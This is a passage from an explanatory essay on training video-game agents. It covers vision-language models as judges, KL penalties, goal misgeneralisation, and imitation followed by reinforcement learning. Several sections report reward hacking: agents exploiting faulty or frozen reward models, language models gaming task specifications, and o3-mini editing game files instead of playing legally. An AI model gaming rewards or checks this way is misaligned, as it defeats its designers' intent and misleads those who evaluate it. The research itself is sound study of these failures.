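The shelter is stronger evidence because the game, not Gemini, determines whether a shelter gets built. An agent that had only learned to get high scores from Gemini would have been unlikely to gather the materials, use the crafting menu and build it. So at least some of the improvement was real. But this is one line of progress in one game, with people giving the instructions. DeepMind also had automatic checks for ASKA, which it used to compare SIMA 1 with SIMA 2. Running them before and after the agent's self-directed practice would have measured the improvement more directly.

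### How well do models judge play?

Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *PlaySuite*, needed a judge for more than 5,000 small games that have no common score. They don't ask their judge, the vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B, how well the player did. They ask it whether particular events are visible in the video, such as a rising score, a new area or a victory screen. A fixed rule then turns the answers into one of five levels:

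| Level | What the video has to show |
|---|---|
| 4, completed | a victory screen or the final credits |
| 3, substantial | a completed objective, or both a new area and a rising score |
| 2, partial | a new area or a rising score |
| 1, minimal | a player in control, with at least two different interactions |
| 0, none | none of these |

Six people rated 60 of the videos. The judge was within one level of an individual human rating 90.4% of the time, while two people were within one level of each other 93.0% of the time. Agreement within one level is a lenient measure because the agents in this benchmark averaged less than level 1 on most kinds of game. A judge that answered "minimal" (level 1) every time would be within one level of every video rated 0, 1 or 2.

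A stricter measure, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when raters agree perfectly. It was 0.624 for the six people and 0.605 with the judge added as a seventh rater, so the judge seems to rate roughly as people do. Agreement among the people alone was modest, which suggests that progress in an unfamiliar game is hard to rate. Among the other models tested as judges, Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better, at 91.6% within one level, but Molmo2-8B reached only 81.2% and Gemma-4-31B, the largest of them, 77.3%.

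The model judge can rate about 277 videos an hour on one graphics processor, or one every 13 seconds, whereas the human judges in the BASALT competition needed more than five minutes per comparison.

Rating a whole video is easier than saying what happened at each moment. Schmid and Frosio showed several models short sequences from Trackmania, a racing game with clean graphics, and asked whether the car was in the middle of the road, whether it was moving forward, and whether it was hitting a barrier. A person had labelled the same footage, which was four and a half minutes long.

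The models did well at judging whether the car was moving forward, but it was doing so about 87% of the time, so a model could score well by always answering yes. Barrier hits were rare and brief. ChatGPT-5.4 caught 92% of them, but 43% of the hits it reported had not happened. Qwen3.5-397B missed about two-thirds of the hits, and more than half of those it reported were false. Both models did far worse in Wreckfest, a demolition derby game with crowded scenes and damaged cars. One model treated an old damage warning on the screen as proof of a new hit.

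A small amount of human labelling helped. Schmid and Frosio used half of their labelled recording to fit a correction that combines a model's answers to all three questions:

$$\hat a_j = \sum_{k=1}^{3} w_{k,j}\,a_k + b_j$$

Here $a_k$ is the model's answer to question $k$, $\hat a_j$ is the corrected answer to question $j$, and the labels determine the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The correction can learn, for example, that a car in the middle of the road is probably not touching a barrier. It raised the share of barrier hits that Nemotron3-Omni detected from 0.2% to 82%, and a little over half of the reported hits were real. The correction helped much less in Wreckfest.

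### Training on a model's labels

In a companion paper, *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (2026), Schmid and Frosio tested whether such labels are good enough to train on. Qwen-3.5 labelled about 21 minutes of human driving in Trackmania. The agent learned to copy the driving, with the labels for the next second and a half as an extra input, much as the Atari agent described earlier learned from target scores. At test time, the researchers could ask it to stay in the middle of the road or away from the middle. They measured the result with a plug-in that read the car's true position, which was not used in training.

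| Instruction | Time in the middle | Time against a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the middle | 37% | 11% |
| Stay in the middle | 43% | 9% |
| None (ordinary cloning) | 45% | 5% |

The agent responded to the instruction, so the labels contained useful information. But a clone trained without labels spent slightly more time in the middle than the agent instructed to stay there, and hit the barriers less. Schmid and Frosio found that the effect of the instruction faded in the second half of the track, as small errors took the car into situations unlike the recordings. They suggest letting the agent drive and having a model label the new recordings, with the model replacing the expert who corrected the kart driver in Super Tux Kart. This would need a more accurate model than the ones they tested.

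### False successes add up when real ones are rare

A judge's accuracy on a balanced test can be a misleading measure of its usefulness for training. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on predicting what robots will do, compared GPT-5's judgments with human labels on 50 successful and 50 failed robot clips. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 78 of the 100 clips. It accepted 66% of the successes and wrongly accepted 10% of the failures.

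Suppose a judge with these error rates picks out the attempts that an agent should learn from. If the agent succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the share of accepted attempts that are real successes is

$$\frac{0.66\,p}{0.66\,p + 0.10\,(1-p)}$$

If an agent succeeds in half its attempts, 87% of the attempts that the judge marks as successes are real successes. The share falls to 42% for an agent that succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and to 26% for one that succeeds in 5%. A beginner would therefore learn mostly from failures that the judge had mistaken for successes.

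This is another reason copying people first may still matter when a model supplies the reward. It makes success more common, so a larger share of the attempts the judge accepts are real successes, which makes its verdicts more reliable.

Researchers can also make the judge stricter. In *VLAW* (2026), a robot judge that answered yes or no passed too many failures. The researchers instead accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 80%, which greatly reduced the number of false successes. A stricter judge also rejects more real successes, but it can still be worthwhile. At a success rate of 5%, if the judge in the example accepted only 40% of successes and 2% of failures, about half of the accepted attempts would be real successes, instead of a quarter.

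In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried a loop similar to SIMA 2's and measured the result separately. A model looked at a Game Boy game, suggested a task, attempted it and judged its own attempt. If it decided it had succeeded, it tried again from a starting position changed by a few random button presses. The researchers then trained the model to copy the attempts it had judged successful.

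The final test had 500 tasks in ten games, half of which were new to the model. A program, not the model, checked for success by comparing the screen with a known image of the completed task. The agent's success rate fell from 40.7% to 22.6% overall, and from 36% to 4% in Pokémon Crystal.

Ashok and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't tell when it had completed a task, though they did not test this directly. The drop was larger in games the model had not practised, so it may also have adapted too closely to the practice games. Several differences could have helped SIMA 2, including its earlier training on a large amount of human play and a judge's rubric that DeepMind had fitted to human preferences. Still, the result shows that this kind of loop can make an agent worse, possibly even while its own judge gives it higher scores.

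### A better judge trains a better agent

The clearest comparison of judges in actual training comes from robotics. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 videos of robots, each with a progress score from 1 to 5 that a person had verified. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 levels on average, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robots, was off by 0.91. The much smaller judge trained for *RoboReward* was off by 0.67.

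To train the judge, the researchers needed examples of failure, but most robot recordings show successful attempts. They kept the videos and changed the instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial failure if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut some successful videos off before the robot finished. Without these artificial failures, the average error of a smaller version of the judge rose from 0.85 to 1.45 levels. Recorded human play in games might need similar treatment if most of the players are skilled.

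They then used the judges as rewards for a real robot arm. The robot started from a policy cloned from demonstrations, and each figure below comes from 20 attempts:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| The specially trained judge | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The two model judges differed by only about a quarter of a level on the video test, but one hardly helped with the monkey and the other raised the success rate to 50%. More accurate judges also produced better policies in simulation. Neither model did as well as a person who simply said whether the robot had succeeded.

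Models may also supply some kinds of reward better than others. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) argues that models trained to reward every step can work well for fine-tuning a pre-trained policy, but guide an agent poorly if it starts from nothing. It proposes using vision-language models to detect success instead. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found that learned progress scores worked better than a learned yes-or-no verdict, but their model gave only one score at the end of each attempt, and their robot already had a cloned policy. In both cases, judging is easier if the agent already knows roughly what to do.

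The judges in these tests are weaker than the best models available in late 2026, and error rates have probably fallen since. Better vision should help most with mistakes like the old damage warning, but it won't determine what the judge should look for.

### What people still specify

In SIMA 2's self-directed practice, people wrote the rubric, chose the passing score and supplied the preferences that Gemini's scores had to match. They chose to deduct points for unnecessary actions, which suits an assistant that follows instructions but could discourage an agent from exploring. They also told the task setter to favour skills that lead to progress in ASKA. A different prompt could have produced an agent with other skills, such as decorating its village.

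The three questions about Trackmania were a choice of this kind. Schmid and Frosio included the one about staying in the middle of the road for driving style, not speed. A fast driver cuts across the inside of a bend, so even a perfectly accurate judge would make the agent slower by rewarding it for staying in the middle.

Breaking the judgement into visible events, as *PlaySuite* does, makes it easier to inspect, but the rule that adds them up is still hand-written. The boat in CoastRunners would probably reach level 3 ("substantial" progress) by entering the lagoon and raising its score, even though the judge would have reported both events correctly.

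A model judge saves people from writing a separate check for every task. One rubric can cover gathering berries, opening a menu and finding a lollipop, including in worlds that a program can't inspect. But a judge that works in one game may fail in the next, as the models did when they went from Trackmania to Wreckfest, so each new game needs some measurement that doesn't come from the judge. This can be fairly quick, since labelling the Trackmania recording took one person less than an hour.

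## Does starting from human play stop an agent from exploiting a faulty reward?

An agent that only copies people has no reward to exploit. But Dreamer 4, SIMA 2 and Player-1 all trained on a reward after copying people, and a faulty reward can shape an agent's behaviour at that stage. Starting from human play offers some protection, because an agent that stays close to it will seldom try exploits that people don't use.

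### Why human habits should help

RL strengthens only behaviour that an agent sometimes tries. This limited the Minecraft agent that never smelted iron, but it helps when the rare behaviour is an exploit. A policy cloned from human play would hardly ever circle during a boat race, so RL might never reinforce circling, even though it earns reward.

Designers can also use a KL penalty to keep the agent near its starting policy, which also kept Minecraft agents from forgetting their skills. Developers of language models use the penalty partly to prevent reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent language-model training omits the penalty.

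With the penalty, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $y$ is a way of playing the game, $R(y)$ is its reward, $\pi_0$ is the pre-trained policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one way of playing to another can't improve the total. This requires $R(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ to be the same for every $y$, and rearranging gives

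$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result and describes it as "exponentially tilting" the starting policy by the reward. *Advantage Matching* (2026) shows that the formula also works for single actions in a long game if the action's long-run advantage replaces the reward.

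### A rare exploit with a large reward

Suppose the pre-trained policy plays as intended 10% of the time, which earns a reward of 1. It uses an exploit once in a million games, which earns 10. Everything else it does earns nothing. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Penalty strength | Intended play | Exploit | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 0.0001% | 90% |
| $\beta = 2$ | 15.5% | 0.01% | 84.5% |
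| $\beta = 1$ | 22.8% | 1.8% | 75.4% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.15% | 99.7% | 0.2% |

The exploit starts out 100,000 times rarer than intended play, but its reward is 9 points higher. At $\beta = 1$, that difference multiplies the exploit's relative probability by $e^9 \approx 8{,}100$, so intended play is still about 12 times as likely. At $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier is $e^{18} \approx 66$ million, which makes the exploit over 600 times as likely as intended play. The two are equally likely at a $\beta$ of about 0.78.

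No value of $\beta$ makes this agent play as intended more than about 24% of the time. A strong penalty keeps its play close to what it was before, while under a weak one it mostly uses the exploit. If the exploit didn't exist, lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would produce intended play in more than 99.9% of games. So a penalty strong enough to prevent an exploit can also prevent much of the improvement that the reward was supposed to bring.

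The formula describes the best policy in theory. In real training, the agent may never try a one-in-a-million exploit, and it is then safer than the table indicates. The agent is more likely to find the exploit if training runs longer or many copies play at once.

### The direction of the penalty matters

The formula applies to the penalty that Hafner and colleagues used for Dreamer 4. Baker and colleagues measured the difference between the two policies in the opposite direction. Their penalty protects well against forgetting but is much weaker against new exploits.

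If an agent starts using the one-in-a-million exploit in 10% of its games and otherwise keeps its old habits, the Dreamer 4 form of the penalty is 1.06 (before multiplying by its strength), and Baker and colleagues' form is 0.11. If the exploit had started at one in a trillion, the Dreamer 4 form would rise to 2.44 and Baker and colleagues' form would stay at 0.11.

This may help explain why one Minecraft agent learned the phantom crafting that Dharna and colleagues describe, even though it trained with Baker and colleagues' penalty. The agent that started from the early-game model had the same reward and penalty but did not use the trick. Whether human play protects an agent therefore seems to depend on which recordings it copies. Nobody has reported repeating the experiment with the penalty reversed.

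### Protection in simulations

The most direct measurements of such penalties come from simulations outside games. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained agents on rewards that tracked the designers' aims reasonably well under ordinary behaviour but failed when optimised.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true aim is to shorten everyone's journey time, but the reward is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. Without a penalty, the agent learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps never arrived.

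The table shows the true reward for this and two other simulations. Numbers closer to zero are better, and each column has its own scale:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Insulin doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no RL | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Faulty reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Faulty reward, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Faulty reward, penalty on situations | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
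| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The KL penalty on actions prevented a collapse in all three simulations. In the traffic simulation, it also let the agent improve on its starting policy, which imitated a common model of human driving. In the other two, the agent performed about as well as its starting policy.

Penalising unusual actions is not always enough. In the insulin task, the faulty reward favours saving money on insulin. An agent can give slightly less than usual at each step, which is a small change in behaviour, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a second network to recognise situations that the starting policy rarely reaches, and penalised the agent for getting into them. A game agent could similarly make many slightly unusual moves that together lead to a situation no player reaches.

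These results are probably optimistic, because the table shows each method at the penalty strength that produced the best true reward. Designers who have only the faulty reward can't choose the strength that way.

### Atari agents that began with an expert

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used a reward model to train Atari agents that began by copying an expert, who had recorded only three to nine games of each title. The training method kept these recordings in memory and continued to favour the expert's actions, but only in situations the recordings showed.

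Agents that started from an expert's play did not always keep playing like the expert. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that has to surface for air. The expert averaged about 74,000 points, which isn't possible without surfacing many times. None of the trained agents learned to surface, including those that had started from the expert's play. Ibarz and colleagues joined separate games into one continuous session, with a small penalty for each lost game. The agents could earn more than the penalty took away by staying underwater and shooting enemies.

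Agents also got stuck when people's judgments supplied the reward. Judges tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring, but the resulting rewards led agents to repeat behaviour that achieved nothing. In Private Eye, adding a reward learned from preferences made the agent play much worse than it did with imitation alone, unless the researchers also trained the reward model on the expert's recordings as examples of good play.

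Ibarz and colleagues also took the finished reward model from a successful run, stopped updating it with new comparisons, and trained a new agent on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent exploited flaws in the reward model, and its predicted reward rose while its actual game score fell sharply. The paper describes these agents as trained "from scratch", which leaves unclear whether they also began by copying the expert. This test alone therefore can't show that starting from human play failed to protect them.

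Agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. When judges kept providing new comparisons, they could mark an exploit as bad once it became common, and the reward model learned to stop rewarding it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a similar failure with a frozen reward model in a small simulated garden. The measured reward rose far above what was possible without exploits, while true performance fell.

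### Rare jackpots

Even a strong KL penalty can fail if a reward occasionally contains an enormous error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is what the designers want and $X$ is the error. They prove that if $X$ is heavy-tailed, meaning its probability falls more slowly than any exponential as errors grow, some policies earn an arbitrarily high measured reward with almost no KL penalty and no improvement in $V$.

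Imagine a game with scoring glitches of different sizes, where larger ones are rarer in human play. The agent can raise its average score by 10 points with either of these:

| Glitch pays | Probability before RL | Probability after RL | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 points | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

The larger glitch is a billion times rarer to begin with, but the penalty for using it is about 500 times smaller. The agent needs to use it so rarely that the rest of its play is unchanged. A designer who looked only at the average score and the KL divergence would see an agent that had improved a great deal while staying very close to human play.

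The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and trial and error is very unlikely to discover a glitch that turns up once in a billion billion games. Designers can also rule out this failure by limiting the reward. Researchers who train agents on Atari games, for example, often count any change in score as at most one point up or down. But some exploits bring only modest gains. The circling boat scored just 20% more than human players, which no sensible limit would have excluded.

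Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty raises the true value as well as the measured one if the errors are not heavy-tailed and are independent of true quality. They tested two reward models for language and found no clear sign of heavy tails, though they did not test game rewards. Independence is less safe to assume. A boat that spends its time hitting targets isn't racing, so the error in its reward grows as it does less of what the designers wanted.

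### A copy is not the player

The KL penalty compares the agent with a network trained to imitate people, and that network can be wrong about what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty can therefore miss behaviour that people would avoid. Suppose no player would jump into a certain pit, but the recordings contain too few pits to rule this out, so the network gives jumping a probability of 0.5%. An agent that also jumps 0.5% of the time receives no penalty for it, although its KL divergence from the real players is infinite.

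The network is least certain in situations the recordings don't cover, so the penalty is weakest there. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator. When something simple but unprecedented happens, a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward can stay within a modest KL limit, no matter how safely the people in the training data behaved. Collecting more data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple new situations keep turning up.

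In one experiment, a language model played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. A fixed KL budget limited how far the agent could diverge from the original model over the whole conversation. With a budget of 20, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and the reward model gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Another language model compared the conversations and rated the original model's teaching above this agent's in 89% of cases.

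The agent incurred most of the penalty at the start. Once a conversation contained several silences, the original model also predicted more silence, so continuing added very little to the penalty. The same might happen with a game agent whose cloned policy can see its recent actions, since such policies already tend to repeat themselves. The penalty would then be large for the agent's first lap around a lagoon but almost zero by its tenth.

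Cohen and colleagues propose comparing the agent with an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure. In theory this restores the protection, but they knew of no practical way to build such an imitator.

### Exploits that people already use

Starting from human play protects an agent only from exploits that people avoid, and some players look for exploits. Speedrunners try to finish a game as fast as possible, and many of their routes use programming errors to pass through walls or skip whole levels.

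At least one large training set, the 38,739 videos chosen by Magne and colleagues, probably includes speedruns. Magne and colleagues got button presses from an on-screen controller display whose main early users were speedrunners, though casual players and other experts now use it too. They chose videos to cover a range of games and skill levels. They filtered out stretches with few button presses, but this wouldn't remove speedruns, which tend to have many. They don't report how many of the videos are speedruns or how often glitches appear.

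Even if the exploit appears in only a small share of the recorded games, it could matter once RL begins. In the example above, suppose it appears in one game in 1,000 instead of one in a million. At $\beta = 1$, it would become about 81 times as likely as intended play, instead of 12 times less likely. The penalty would then help preserve the exploit, because giving it up would mean departing from the recordings.

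Whether an agent should use a glitch depends on what its designers want. An agent built to set speed records should, but one built to test whether a level is playable should not. Filtering out videos with words such as "speedrun" in their titles would remove many examples of glitches, but it would miss tricks that ordinary players use without mentioning them.

### Few direct tests in games

Very few experiments from 2025 or 2026 seem to measure reward hacking in game agents pre-trained on human play. Dharna and colleagues' account of phantom crafting appeared in 2026 but describes agents from 2022. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, including Atari games. It compared standard RL algorithms and different reward designs, and found that reward design significantly affected how often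 hacking occurred, but it did not compare agents that had copied people with agents that had not.

More recent evidence comes from language models, which also begin by imitating people, though mostly through text. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models tasks with unintended ways to score highly. Every model they tested exploited these at a noticeable rate in most of the eight settings, and RL training for reasoning raised the rate substantially. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), models playing a small text-based game could edit its files instead of making legal moves. OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 37% of its actions overall, but the rate ranged from zero to 80% depending on the prompt.

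Pre-training on human writing doesn't rule out exploits in these models. It may help them find some, because people write a great deal about how computer files work. Recordings of play contain less such knowledge, so these models' exploit rates may not carry over to game agents. One could test this directly by training agents on the same faulty reward in a game with a known exploit, starting some from random policies and others from policies cloned from human play, and counting how often each group uses the exploit at several penalty strengths.

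### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also go wrong when its reward is correct. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

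This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. It differs from reward hacking because the CoinRun agent earned a low reward for doing the wrong thing, whereas the circling boat earned a high one. Repairing the reward function would not help, because "reach the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same reward in every training level.

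Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to head right rather than to find the wall. The success rate is misleading because an agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it in passing. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a trained agent got the coin in 59% of altered levels, but a player that just moved right with random jumps got it in 55.5%.

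An agent can learn the wrong goal even if that goal doesn't perfectly match the right one during training. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where finding keys was the hard part. When placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

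Adding levels of the same kind doesn't solve this, because the number of levels matters less than whether they distinguish between the possible goals. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth.

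Designers can apply this remedy only if they know which goals an agent might confuse, and researchers are still studying how to predict that. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in over 250 new environments.

### Recordings can fit several goals too

Copying people doesn't remove the ambiguity about the goal. If every recorded player runs right and picks up the coin at the end, the recordings fit "get the coin", "reach the end" and "keep moving right" equally well. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to infer a player's reward function from their behaviour. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour perfectly but lead to different actions in a situation nobody recorded.

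In most videos of a new Minecraft world, the player starts by gathering wood. They might do so because they need tools, because they have no wood yet, or because they always begin that way. A cloned agent given a full set of tools at the start would behave differently depending on which of these reasons it had learned. Another thousand hours of ordinary openings would do little to show which one that was.

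Recordings of people playing many different games might still help in a case like CoinRun. People who see a coin halfway through a level usually take it, and recordings of many platform games would include many examples of this. A policy trained on them might go for the coin even if RL had only rewarded coins at the right-hand end of the level. Nobody seems to have run this test, which would need only the original CoinRun levels and a policy pre-trained on other games.

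## Can an agent trained on human play become better than the people it copied?

Even a perfect clone of human players makes their mistakes as often as they do. Real clones often play worse than the people they imitate, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note for chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The Minecraft agent described earlier overtook its contractors at making iron pickaxes only after reinforcement learning. But under some conditions, a clone can beat every player in its recordings without any reward.

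### Taking a vote

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this can happen. Suppose $k$ players made the recordings, and each of them is equally likely to be the one playing in any situation $x$. With unlimited data, the clone's probability for an action $y$ is the average of theirs:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

If the clone picks its actions at random with these probabilities, its expected reward is the average of the players' expected rewards, which can't be higher than the best player's.

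A clone that always picks its most likely action is different, because it is in effect taking a vote. Imagine three chess players, each of whom always finds the best move in one part of the game and picks at random among ten moves in the rest. The table shows how often each of them finds the best move:

| | Opening | Middlegame | Endgame | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
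| Ben | 10% | 100% | 10% | 40% |
| Carla | 10% | 10% | 100% | 40% |
| Clone that picks at random | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Clone that picks the likeliest move | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the opening, the clone gives Anna's move, which is the best one, a probability of 40%. Ben and Carla spread their guesses across the moves, so each of the nine bad moves gets less than 7%. The best move gets the highest probability in every part of the game, even though each player is bad at two thirds of it.

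A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, moves a policy between these two ways of choosing by making the probability of each action proportional to $\bar f(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}$. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities do not change. In the example, the clone plays the best move 80% of the time at $\tau = 0.5$ and 99% of the time at $\tau = 0.25$.

Voting removes only the mistakes that players make in different ways. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, a clone that picks the most likely move falls into it every time.

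### Chess learned from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games from the chess website Lichess. They trained three networks, using only games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. They trained each network to predict the next character in the text of a game, without giving it the board or the rules. A network lost if it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

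At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both played at around 1,500. This is a large gain, since a player rated 1,500 would normally score about 95% against one rated 1,000, and changing the temperature requires no further training.

Most of the gain from lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions. The researchers had Stockfish, a strong chess program, estimate the chance of winning after each move by the 1,000-capped network. Lowering the temperature raised this chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment, and that they don't all make the same blunder.

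The network capped at 1,500 did not beat its cap. Zhang and colleagues think its training games were not varied enough. In common positions, moves varied most in the 1,000 set, less in the 1,300 set and least in the 1,500 set. A pattern across only three networks does not prove the explanation, and the researchers could measure variety only in positions that came up many times, which excludes most of the middlegame.

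*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes something similar in Maia, a set of chess networks that each imitate players of one rating. The weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they copied. The one trained on players rated 1,900 to 1,999 plays hundreds of rating points below them, except perhaps in very fast games, where people have little time to think. Strong players probably plan further ahead, and a network that picks a move without looking ahead can't learn that planning by averaging over many players.

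Zhang and colleagues say their networks only remove errors. They found no evidence that the networks played moves a human expert couldn't have found.

Always choosing the likeliest action may also work less well in video games. Players mostly repeat their last action, so the agent might press the forward key and never release it.

### What winning and losing added in Go

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, shows what a reward can add after copying stops improving an agent. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy on 30 million positions from an online Go server. The policy predicted 57% of expert moves in games outside its training data.

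They then made a copy of this policy and trained it by RL against earlier versions of itself. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero on every move before the end. After a day of training on 50 graphics processors, the new policy won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only on human play. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without searching ahead.

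The paper compares that 85% with the 11% of games that an earlier network, trained only on human games, won against Pachi. This comparison overstates the reward's effect. AlphaGo's own human-trained policy won 55% of its games against a version of Pachi that searched four times as much, so a good part of the difference came from better imitation.

The finished program also searched through possible continuations before each move. Silver and colleagues rated several versions on a scale where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games:

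| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Human-trained policy, no search | 1,517 |
| With search, judging positions by quick simulated games | 2,416 |
| With search and a value network as well | 2,890 |
| The same, spread over many computers | 3,140 |

In October 2015, the last of these versions beat the European champion Fan Hui, who had a rating of 2,908, by five games to none.

Search accounts for most of the improvement, but it also depends on the rule for winning, which determines the result of each simulated game. The value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position, was trained on the results of 30 million games that the RL-trained policy played against itself. Without the rule for winning, AlphaGo would have had only the policy in the top row.

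The policy trained on human play worked better inside the search than the stronger RL-trained policy, presumably because people consider a range of promising moves, while RL optimizes for the single best move.

### How AlphaStar kept using human games

StarCraft II is a harder game to explore. Two players build bases and armies in real time, see only part of the map, and make thousands of decisions in about ten minutes. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's highest league in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe its training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They first trained it to imitate players in the top 22%, using 971,000 recorded games, and then fine-tuned it on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200.

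The clone's average rating was 3,699, which put it above 84% of human players but about 2,500 points below the winning players it was last trained to copy. After 44 days of RL, the final agents were rated between 5,835 and 6,275, above 99.8% of players. The main reward was again +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

That reward says nothing about how to win. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground troops. If it starts building aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, so RL discourages aircraft before the agent has learned to fly them. Vinyals and colleagues therefore used human games throughout the training:

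- The agents started from the cloned policy.
- A KL penalty discouraged them from moving away from it.
- In part of the training, an agent drew a strategy from a human game, such as the first 20 things the player built, and earned extra reward for following it.

A smaller experiment, on one map and with shorter training, measured what each of these contributed. The ratings use a scale on which a player who never does anything gets zero:

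| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Cloning only | 936 |
| RL starting from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies as well | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning without human data produced an agent weaker than the game's own "very easy" computer opponent, which is rated 418. Training the clone further with only the reward raised its rating by just 84 points. Most of the improvement came when this further training continued to use the human games.

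The extra reward for following human strategies is partly hand-written. People decided that it should compare building orders and chose how to compare them, but they didn't have to say which order was good because the recordings supplied thousands of examples.

### Easy to write and still necessary

AlphaGo and AlphaStar badly needed a reward for winning, since the versions trained only to imitate human play were far weaker than the final agents. That reward was easy to specify because the rules of Go and StarCraft define who won, and a program can check this in a few lines of code. How much an agent needs a reward is a separate question from how hard the reward is to specify. The agents that built houses in the BASALT competitions were far worse than people, so a reward could have helped them too, but nobody could write down what made a house good.

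Even an agent with a perfect definition of winning still has to learn how to win. To help with this, AlphaStar's designers used human games. Vinyals and colleagues note that OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at the battle game Dota 2, used handcrafted rewards instead. Later chess and Go programs used neither and reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves from scratch.

### When winning against copies of oneself is not enough

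Those successes came in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In theory, enough self-play in such games leads to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, but this isn't guaranteed when players have to cooperate.

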